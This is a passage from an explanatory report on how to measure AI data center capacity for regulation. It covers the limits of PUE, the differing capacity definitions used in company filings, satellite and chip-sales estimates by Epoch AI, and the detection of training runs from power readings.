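Water use also complicates the comparison. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of large data center operators, notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. An operator can evaporate water instead of running electric chillers, and PUE doesn't count that water. The EU scheme grades water use separately, which Peters criticizes for pushing operators toward cooling that uses more electricity. That trade-off is real, but showing both grades at least lets readers see it.

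Seasonal variation in PUE is easier to handle. Patterson and colleagues say operators should report PUE only as an annual figure, because a winter reading at a site cooled with outside air could be far too low.

An annual figure still depends on how busy the site is, because some equipment uses nearly as much power at half load as at full load. Suppose a site with 100 MW of IT equipment has 20 MW of fixed overhead and another 10 MW that varies with the IT load. At full load its PUE is 1.30. At 60% load, the IT equipment uses 60 MW and the overhead 26 MW, which gives a PUE of 1.43. The site would drop from a C to a D without any change to the building. New campuses that fill up in stages are especially likely to have this problem.

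Peak PUE can therefore be higher or lower than average PUE. Hot days raise the peak ratio above the average, while low load raises the average above the ratio at full capacity, so no single factor converts one into the other.

### How better cooling can make PUE worse

Server fans are inside the box, so their power counts as IT load. Patterson and colleagues illustrate the problem with three data centers that do the same work, one with fans in both the building and the servers, one with fans only in the servers, and one with fans only in the building. The one with fans only in the servers gets the best PUE because all its fan power counts as IT energy, but only a comparison of total energy can show which is the most efficient.

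Liquid cooling makes the problem much bigger because it replaces most of the server fans. The table compares an air-cooled site with a liquid-cooled site that does the same computing.

| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 100 MW | 92 MW |
| Cooling and electrical overhead | 30 MW | 29 MW |
| Facility power | 130 MW | 121 MW |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.32 |

The liquid-cooled site uses 7% less power but has a worse PUE, because its IT load is 8% lower and its overhead is only 3% lower. PUE gets worse whenever IT load falls by a larger percentage than overhead. The drop in IT load would also distort a threshold based on it. A rule for sites with an IT load of 95 MW or more would cover the air-cooled site but miss the liquid-cooled one, although both do the same amount of computing.

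The figures in the table are invented, but Vertiv, a company that sells cooling equipment, studied a real case with NVIDIA. According to Vertiv's *Understanding the Limitations of PUE in Evaluating Liquid Cooling Efficiency*, the air-cooled data center drew 2,563 kW, of which 1,860 kW went to IT equipment, for a PUE of 1.38. Moving about three-quarters of the cooling to liquid and changing the air and water temperatures cut server fan power by 80% and total power by 10.2%, but lowered PUE by only 3.3%.

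PUE improved in that study because the overhead fell by about 18% and the IT load by only 7%. So switching to liquid cooling doesn't always raise PUE, but PUE reflected only about a third of the saving. In one intermediate step, total power fell by 1.8% and PUE didn't change. Vertiv has a commercial reason to point this out, since its products are harder to sell if their savings are undervalued. But the arithmetic is simple, and *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the same effect.

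### Moving the boundary inside the server

Patterson and colleagues proposed two further ratios to repair this:

ITUE = total energy used by the IT equipment ÷ energy used by its computing parts

TUE = PUE × ITUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by the computing parts

ITUE (IT-power usage effectiveness) applies the logic of PUE inside the server, where processors, memory and storage are computing parts and fans, power supplies and voltage regulators are overhead. TUE (total-power usage effectiveness) covers everything from the site's power supply to the chips. Moving a fan from the server to the building doesn't change TUE, because the numerator includes fan power either way.

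In the liquid cooling example, suppose the computing parts use 85 MW at each site. The air-cooled site then has a TUE of 1.53 and the liquid-cooled site has a TUE of 1.42, so the site that uses less power has the lower TUE.

In an example from Patterson and colleagues, two data centers have the same cooling, but one has 10,000 cheap servers and the other has 10,000 efficient ones. Both types of server use 198 watts for computing, but the cheap one draws 330 watts in total and the efficient one 266, mainly because the efficient one has better power supplies.

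| | Cheap servers | Efficient servers |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 3.30 MW | 2.66 MW |
| Overhead | 1.98 MW | 1.98 MW |
| Facility power | 5.28 MW | 4.64 MW |
| PUE | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| ITUE | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| TUE | 2.67 | 2.34 |

The efficient servers cut the site's power by 12%, but on the EU scale they would take it from an E to an F.

TUE is much harder to measure than PUE. Patterson and colleagues tried to measure it on Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but had power readings only for whole cabinets. In January 2011 the cabinets drew an average of 5,260 kW, and their power supplies delivered 4,210 kW. Vendors often keep the efficiency of the later conversion steps secret, so Patterson and colleagues assumed that 84% of the delivered power reached the computing parts, based on public information about other supercomputers. This gave an ITUE of 1.49 and, with the building's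 PUE of 1.25, a TUE of 1.86. The power readings covered a single month, although Patterson and colleagues say all three ratios should be annual.

Even a perfectly measured TUE has the same flaw as PUE, in that it can get worse when a site uses less power. If new processors cut the efficient servers' computing power from 198 watts to 150 and nothing else changed, the site would use 10% less power, but its TUE would rise from 2.34 to 2.77. TUE also requires a definition of computing. For example, a hard disk uses much of its power to spin, but Patterson and colleagues suggest counting all storage as computing for consistency.

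### Work per unit of energy

None of these ratios includes the amount of computing done. Patterson and colleagues wanted to divide useful work by the site's total energy, like miles per gallon for a car, but said nobody had a workable definition of useful work for machines that run so many different programs.

A data center full of ten-year-old servers that do almost nothing can get an A on a grade based on PUE. Uptime Institute has raised this problem with the EU. In *EU EED labeling scheme*, Dietrich and Rahkonen (2025) asked the Commission to rename the label's "energy efficiency" grade "PUE", since an international standard defines energy efficiency as work delivered per unit of energy. After the Commission published its draft rating scheme in 2026, Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objected in April that the draft "does not address IT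 infrastructure efficiency".

The usual defense of PUE is that it was meant to rate the building, not the computing, and the building's operator often has no control over the servers. Colocation companies, which rent space to customers who bring their own machines, may not know what is in the racks. Dietrich and Rahkonen describe two such companies that asked their tenants for server and storage capacities and got answers from fewer than 5%, and they suggest requiring the equipment's owners to report instead.

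The Green Grid, the industry group that introduced PUE in 2007, has published a method for estimating how much work ordinary servers can do, and Uptime Institute has one for servers with AI chips. Both methods measure capacity, so they don't show whether anyone uses it. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, similarly criticizes European monitoring for tracking PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

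Linklaters says the July draft requires a review by the end of 2028 that could add performance indicators for IT equipment. Until then, PUE is likely to remain the main measure. Donnellan and colleagues attribute its success to how easy it is to calculate from data that almost every operator already has. An operator needs two energy readings and no cooperation from tenants. Measures based on server components or useful work may be better in principle, but they need data that many operators can't get.

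PUE also works well for tracking one building over time, which is its best use. Donnellan and colleagues advise against using it to compare a few sites that differ in design, climate or reliability requirements, which is roughly what a public label encourages people to do.

### Compute per megawatt

For AI regulation, the biggest problem with measuring capacity by power is that newer chips do more computing per megawatt, which no version of PUE can fix. Google's data center campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how fast computing per megawatt rises, because its buildings are nearly identical on the outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building has 79 MW of IT power, and infers which chips are inside from what Google was likely to have at the time.

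| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The whole campus now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI expects about 2,290 in 2028. By then, its IT power would have grown by two-thirds and its compute would be 4.5 times as large.

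The last two rows are projections, and Epoch AI has revised such figures before, as when it cut its estimate for the Shackelford campus by 14%. Google could also put new chips in the older buildings, which would raise the campus average further. But even a 50% error would be small next to the tenfold difference between the first building and the last. By comparison, an average data center with a PUE of 1.52 could support only 52% more computing on the same facility power if it eliminated all its overhead.

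The computing capacity that a given sum buys also changes over time. Epoch AI assumes the same cost per megawatt every year, so it estimates that each building costs about $3 billion. On that assumption, the money that bought 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 would buy 400,000 in 2028.

Compute per megawatt also varies between sites at any one time. In December 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less compute, with about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt compared with 1,240 at Abilene. New Carlisle was the largest operating site by IT power but the third largest by compute.

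A cluster at the revoked US order's threshold would need about 100 MW of IT power in Omaha's first building but only 10 MW in the fifth. A regulator that set the threshold at 100 MW in 2024 would have to halve it about every 15 months to keep it matched to the same amount of computing.

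## What companies mean by contracted, active and energized capacity

A rule that counts megawatts must specify when capacity starts to count, because companies publish capacity figures long before any chip runs. For example, the *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, lists more than 850 MW of "active power" at the end of 2025 and about 3.1 GW of "contracted power capacity". The shareholder letter in the same document sets a goal of more than 8 GW of active power by 2030, over nine times the 2025 level.

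### From announcement to use

A data center usually passes through eight stages, and each leaves different evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has made a plan public | Press release |
| Land and grid request | A developer controls a site and has asked a utility for power | Deed or lease option, application to the utility |
| Contracted | Someone has signed for the power, the building or the computing | Signed agreement, securities filing |
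| Under construction | Crews are at work | Building permits, photographs |
| Energized | The site can draw power | Utility's approval, first meter readings |
| Chips installed | Servers are in the racks | Delivery and asset records |
| In service | Customers can use tested machines | Customer acceptance, first revenue |
| In use | Chips are doing work | Power readings, logs of chip-hours |

Either the building or its power supply can be ready first. In late 2025 some of CoreWeave's sites ran late although power was available. Management blamed a third party's slow construction of powered shells, which are buildings with a power supply but unfinished interiors, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the earnings call. AllMind's *Q4 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call* records that the company had resolved the delays by the next call. A finished building can also sit waiting for its grid connection.

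One campus can also be at several stages at once, like Galaxy's Helios site, which had far more power approved than delivered.

The last few stages are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Before customers get new hardware, operators run it continuously under stress to find defects, a process called burn-in. Revenue is good evidence that a customer has accepted the machines, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone is using them. CoreWeave, for example, mostly sells computing through take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. Confirming use requires power readings or workload logs.

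### Requests for power that nobody may need

Grid requests are the weakest evidence of future capacity, because they cost developers little. A developer that wants one 500 MW site can apply to four utilities and build wherever it gets a connection first, which creates 2 GW of requests for a single 500 MW project.

By late 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had more than 200 GW of requests from large loads, mostly data centers, which was over twice the grid's record demand. ERCOT found that data centers connected between 2022 and 2024 drew about half the power they had requested. In an adjusted 2025 forecast, it therefore roughly halved data center requests and assumed they would start six months later.

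Some utilities now charge developers for power they request but don't use. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that makes new data centers above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's data center requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the other 17 GW may have been real projects whose developers went to a state with easier terms or lacked the money for a 12-year commitment. The remaining 13 GW isn't certain to be built either, but its developers have accepted a large bill if they don't use the power.

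A 2025 Texas law requires customers asking to connect 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. They don't have to disclose requests in other states. The grid operator ERCOT also tracks large loads by status, from those with no studies yet to those it has observed drawing power. This tracking is the most useful part for counting capacity, because a single total would combine early-stage requests with loads already in operation.

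### What CoreWeave counts as active

The glossary in CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 public offering has entries for "chips" and "rack" but not for active power or contracted power. Its closest entry defines the company's data centers as sites, or portions of sites, "for which we are receiving active power", which suggests that active means energized. On that reading, CoreWeave could count a hall as active as soon as electricity reaches it, before installing any servers. Because a portion of a site can count as a data center, the 43 data centers CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 needn't be 43 buildings.

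The table shows the two figures over time. The first row comes from CoreWeave's filing to go public, as reported by Bisnow (2025). The 2025 figures come from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and its annual report. The 2026 figures come from MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), The Energy Mag (2026) and *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). All the figures are approximate, and CoreWeave gives several only as "over" some amount.

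| Date | Active | Contracted | Contracted ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW | 3.6 |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 4.9 |
| End of 2025 | 850 MW | 3.1 GW | 3.6 |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 3.5 GW | 3.5 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 2.5 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 2.7 |

CoreWeave's active power passed 1.3 GW, the amount it had under contract at the end of 2024, in the second quarter of 2026. Its contracted figure was therefore a decent forecast of active power about a year and a half later. But regulators shouldn't expect the ratio of contracted to active power to stay constant. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added more than 900 MW of contracted power and only about 200 MW of active power. It raised its forecast of capital spending for the year but left its year-end target for active power at just over 1.85 GW, so spending is a poor guide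 to how much power is active.

Revenue gives a rough check on what "active" means. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's active power grew by about half and its revenue by 23%. In the third, active power grew by 13% and revenue by 42%. Perhaps the power CoreWeave switched on in the spring only started earning money in the summer, which would fit the idea that "active" comes before "in service". But the company also raised prices by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and it is unclear from these figures how much of the revenue growth came from new power and how much from higher prices.

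CoreWeave's "contracted" capacity is power the company has secured, and much of it may have no customer yet. On the November 2025 earnings call, management said that more than 1 GW of the 2.9 GW contracted by September was still for sale. CoreWeave reports its sales to customers separately, in dollars, and gives two totals for the end of 2025: $60.7 billion of remaining performance obligations and $66.8 billion of revenue backlog.

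Capacity figures can also refer to either gross power or IT load. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, became one of CoreWeave's landlords under a 12-year contract worth $10.2 billion, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025). It has equated nearly 100 MW of gross capacity with about 70 MW of critical IT load. If CoreWeave's 1.7 GW is IT load, it could power about 1.2 million H100s. If it is gross power, the same ratio leaves about 1.2 GW for IT equipment, enough for roughly 800,000 H100s.

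### An AI developer that counts in dollars

AI developers often own very little of the capacity they use. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its prospectus describes its computing mainly by how much money it has promised to spend. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $417 billion in deals starting in 2026 or 2027 and another $125–150 billion in deals starting between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion.

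In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately mentions up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding both to her total gives $788–813 billion, so the two accounts probably differ on whether they include these newer deals. A filing on November 2 disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

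Narrower categories give much smaller figures. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Anthropic might therefore count as very small under a rule for companies that own large clusters, but it would be among the largest in the world under a rule for companies that use them.

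Analysts have to add up announced deals to estimate a company's capacity in gigawatts. 22V Research (2026) used this method to estimate that Anthropic would go from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, though it acknowledged that the timing could be imprecise. Analysts can't calculate capacity by dividing contract values by a standard price, because the price per gigawatt varies widely between deals. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 GW, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, or about $2 billion a year per gigawatt. Its first deal with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year for a capacity that PitchBook (2026) lists as more than 300 MW, or about $50 billion a year per gigawatt.

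Computing doesn't cost 25 times as much from one supplier as from the other. The 5 GW is a maximum that Amazon may take years to reach, while the $100 billion is a minimum. SpaceX's price covers two clusters, and the 300 MW may cover only one of them.

Contracts also differ in how binding they are. The first SpaceX deal runs to May 2029 and is worth more than $40 billion over its full term, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, is committed at any time. Adding this deal to 20-year agreements in one total implies that both are equally certain. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors to separate contracted capacity from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online".

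### The same megawatts, counted four times

Four companies can each claim the same capacity without any of them lying. Galaxy has leased 526 MW of critical IT load at Helios to CoreWeave:

- Galaxy, the landlord, can report 526 MW leased.
- CoreWeave, the cloud company, can include those 526 MW in its contracted power.
- The chip supplier, almost certainly NVIDIA, can count 526 MW of demand for its systems.
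- An AI developer that rents the computing can announce that it has secured 526 MW.

Adding up the four announcements gives 2.1 GW. If Galaxy used its gross figure of 800 MW, the sum would be 2.4 GW, but the site would still have 526 MW of IT load.

The overlap is easy to remove when both parties name the deal. SpaceX's prospectus lists the 300 MW and more than 220,000 chips that the company rents to Anthropic at Colossus. That is about 1.4 kW per chip, close to the 1.45 kW of IT power per H100 calculated earlier, so the 300 MW is probably IT load. An analyst could match this entry to Anthropic's own and count the capacity once.

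Larger deals are harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google and Amazon report their Anthropic arrangements only within much larger totals in their filings. Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, expects Anthropic to need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Google probably counts some of that capacity in its cloud backlog too, but outsiders can't tell how much. A fifth company may also claim some of the capacity, since Augment describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a specially created company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

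A regulator can avoid most of this by collecting capacity figures from one kind of company, such as site operators, and asking for each site's address. Company totals can't be safely added together without that information.

### How far to trust a securities filing

Filings have a big advantage over press releases and grid requests because US securities law lets investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sue a company over materially false statements in them. In January 2026, for example, shareholders filed a proposed class action against CoreWeave and some of its executives, alleging that they had overstated the company's ability to meet customer demand.

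But nobody verifies the megawatts before a company publishes them. According to the cover of CoreWeave's prospectus, the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Outside auditors check the financial statements, which don't include active power.

Investors also have the strongest legal protection against false statements about the late stages. CoreWeave's figure of 850 MW at the end of 2025 describes the past, so it was either true or false on that date. The 8 GW goal is a forecast, and CoreWeave tells investors in its annual report not to rely on forecasts. US law generally shields companies from liability for forecasts if they label them as forecasts and explain the risks, though the statutory shield doesn't cover initial public offerings. The 3.1 GW of contracted power combines the fact that CoreWeave had signed the contracts with a prediction that the power will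 arrive.

The lack of common definitions weakens even statements of fact. A figure for active power is hard to prove false if the company never defined the term, and two companies can use the term for different stages or boundaries. Companies raising money have an incentive to choose the definition that gives the largest number.

A regulatory threshold would reverse that incentive. A company could advertise its gross power to investors but report only its IT load to a regulator, leaving out halls that have power but no servers yet, and both figures could be honest. To prevent this, the rule has to specify which stage of capacity counts and whether to measure gross power or IT load. The regulator should also ask for the contracted, energized and in-service figures separately, all for the same date.

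## What outsiders can count from satellites, permits and sales

Outsiders can check some capacity figures without a company's help. A large data center has outdoor cooling equipment, its owner needs permits to run diesel generators, and its chips come from manufacturers that mostly publish their revenue. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate the power and chips at individual sites, and separately adds up the chips that manufacturers have sold.

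### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI learns of most sites through company announcements, news reports and social media. It finds others by accident. Researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, for example, came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In Mississippi, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation.

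The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Researchers identify the type of cooling equipment in the images, count the units and note features such as the number and width of the fans.
2. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns those features into a cooling capacity for each unit.
3. The researchers add up the units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power, and multiplying it by peak PUE gives facility power.
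4. They divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. A Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, gets a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model puts their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This close match tests only the model's estimate of cooling capacity, not the building's IT power. Epoch AI estimates 79 MW of IT power for each building on the Omaha campus, so either the towers have a lot of spare capacity or they serve more than one building. By that estimate, treating cooling capacity as IT power would overstate the building's IT power by a factor of more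 than two.

### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it has a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data, so the model may be less accurate on new sites than this range suggests.

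Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that the real figure is between 71 and 140 MW. If a law covered sites with at least 100 MW of IT power, and errors in both directions were equally likely, Epoch AI would have to estimate 140 MW before a regulator could be 90% sure that the law applied. Product specifications allow for larger errors, up to a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

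Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power capacity of the Stargate campus at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The total for all eight buildings is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, which is above 1 GW whichever estimate is right. With the same IT share, though, IT power would be between about 780 MW and 1.06 GW, so whether the campus passed a 1 GW threshold for IT power would depend on the estimate.

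The worst errors come from misreading the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW is unrealistic for a building of that size, but it could much more easily have missed a misreading that added 30%.

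Permits can help outsiders estimate a data center's power capacity. US data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but it increasingly falls short of it at the largest AI sites. Permits also describe plans, which change, and local governments differ in what they publish.

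The method doesn't work at all for some sites, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Compute per megawatt also varies so much between sites that a wrong guess about the chips can distort the compute estimate as much as a wrong fan count.

Satellite images also show a site only on the days it was photographed. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, draws straight lines between observations, although capacity probably rises in jumps as buildings open. A regulator could not use such a line to find the date a site passed a threshold.

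### Adding up the chips that manufacturers sell

Counting sales avoids the double counting that comes from adding up companies' announcements, because each chip has only one designer, however many companies later claim its capacity. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a calculation that comes down to:

Chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports its computing revenue each quarter ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025) but doesn't consistently split it by chip model. Epoch AI estimates the split from remarks on earnings calls and takes prices from press reports and analysts. It has less information about other makers, as the table shows. The last two columns are estimates for the first quarter of 2024 from Epoch AI's sales data, with 90% ranges.

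| Maker | Main evidence | Chip | Estimated units (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and chip prices | H100 and H200 | 551,000 (467,000–647,000) |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom and estimated production cost | TPU v5p | 83,000 (59,000–110,000) |
| AMD | Reported revenue and chip prices | MI300X | 34,000 (25,000–47,000) |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | Ascend 910C | 12,500 (6,250–25,000) |
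| Amazon | A company disclosure, known sites and analysts' estimates | Trainium2 | 125,000 (no range) |

The top of Epoch AI's range is 1.4 times the bottom for Nvidia and four times the bottom for Huawei. Epoch AI calls its Huawei ranges "relatively unprincipled" and has the least confidence in its Amazon estimates.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a good test of Epoch AI's model. He disclosed that by October 2025, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it meant 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined count was only 2% too low, but its total in H100-equivalents was about 7% too low if each Blackwell counts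 as 2.5 H100s.

Even for Nvidia, uncertain prices make it hard to estimate chip sales from revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips brought in about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000. Huang's figures work out to $25,000 a chip, but they also put total revenue at $100 billion, and Epoch AI hasn't fully explained the difference.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated cumulative worldwide sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of those chips were running, because they take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The estimate of operating capacity is therefore a third higher with the shorter delay.

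The range would be wider if it included errors in the sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that mostly span a factor of about two. Some errors should cancel in a global total, but a mistake that affects many figures at once, such as overestimating Nvidia's prices, would not. The total also doesn't subtract retired chips, which probably matters little while sales grow so fast that recent chips make up most of the stock.

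Any total also goes out of date quickly because capacity is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. According to its *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

### How much of the total anyone can locate

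Dividing the compute at known sites by the compute deployed worldwide gives the share that the site database covers. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of global deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10–20% of existing capacity.

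Coverage has grown more slowly since September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 44% coverage across 86 sites. Ten more sites added only two percentage points, probably in part because the world total was also growing.

The 96 sites have 15.1 GW of IT power. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a ratio between those for New Carlisle and Abilene, they would hold about 15 million H100-equivalents. The world would then have about 33 million in operation if the sites cover 46% of the total, but 50 million if they cover 30% and 19 million if they cover 79%. Uncertainty that large would make an international cap on total capacity hard to enforce.

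Many of the missing chips are probably in smaller data centers. Epoch AI says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, says satellites can readily detect sites of about 10 MW or more, which is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, electricity records are more useful than images. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s, the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals, would use about 26 kW with cooling, the same as 20 American homes. It would also use that power day and night, unlike most businesses. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged 50 kW or more, only six had a similarly steady load.

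Sales data help identify who owns AI chips, but not where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Accurate records from those five companies would therefore cover more capacity than Epoch AI can find by looking for buildings.

Ownership still doesn't show who uses the chips. Meta and Google run advertising and recommendation systems on many of theirs, and cloud companies rent theirs out on terms that are often secret. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five developers with the most compute, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

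### Huawei's site at Horinger

The method depends heavily on US permits and company statements, so a Chinese site is a harder test. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which examines a campus in Inner Mongolia. The study describes three zones where satellite images show that data centers have replaced villages. Only two of the zones have cooling equipment on the scale that AI needs.

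Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates buildings from small details in satellite images. It counts Building 1 as operating from June 2025 because some of the cooling fans have colored smears in the image, a sign that they were spinning. A later image seems to show water vapor above the towers. The evidence for Building 4 includes cars parked in front. For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government notice from September 2026 that the building had passed its completion filing, and allowed three more months for installing servers.

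By this count, three buildings at Horinger were operating in November 2026, with 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center by compute, has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, because its Huawei Ascend chips do far less computing per megawatt. Comparing countries by data center power rather than compute would make China look much closer to the United States.

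Cottier and Bye also give a figure of up to 286 MW for the campus, while Epoch AI expects 216 MW when Building 2 opens. The difference seems to come mostly from assumptions about how full the buildings are. Epoch AI reduces each building's capacity to 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district. Without that reduction, its estimate would be about 284 MW. Nobody outside Huawei knows whether these buildings match the district average, and a new AI hall could easily be fuller than an ordinary one.

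No one has published a true figure to compare with the estimate, so the study shows that the method can produce a detailed and plausible answer in China, but not that the answer is right. The finding that Horinger has far less compute than Colossus 2 is more reliable than the exact numbers, because even twice the estimated compute would be about 15% of Colossus 2's.

Epoch AI's database also includes a larger Chinese site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, which "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Customs records suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. That would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, even counting only the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The two sites hold about 200,000, so coverage of China is probably well below 46%.

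### What power readings reveal about training

Spinning fans show that a data center is working, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Its pattern of electricity use can help distinguish the two. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, in a steady pulse. Chips that serve customers handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use varies without a fixed rhythm.

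Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested on real hardware whether a chip's power use reveals the type of computing it is doing. They recorded the power of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. But they measured power at the chip, 10 million times a second, and a regulator is more likely to have a meter where power enters the building.

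*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from the pulse they create in a datacentre's power use. The method uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the pulse as it speeds up or slows down, which happens in real runs when one slow chip holds up the rest. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so ordinary smart meters, which record every 15 minutes or every hour, are too slow.

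A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that only served customers would set off about three alarms a day. A site that was training would set them off almost continuously, so a regulator could avoid most false alarms by waiting for a signal that lasts for hours.

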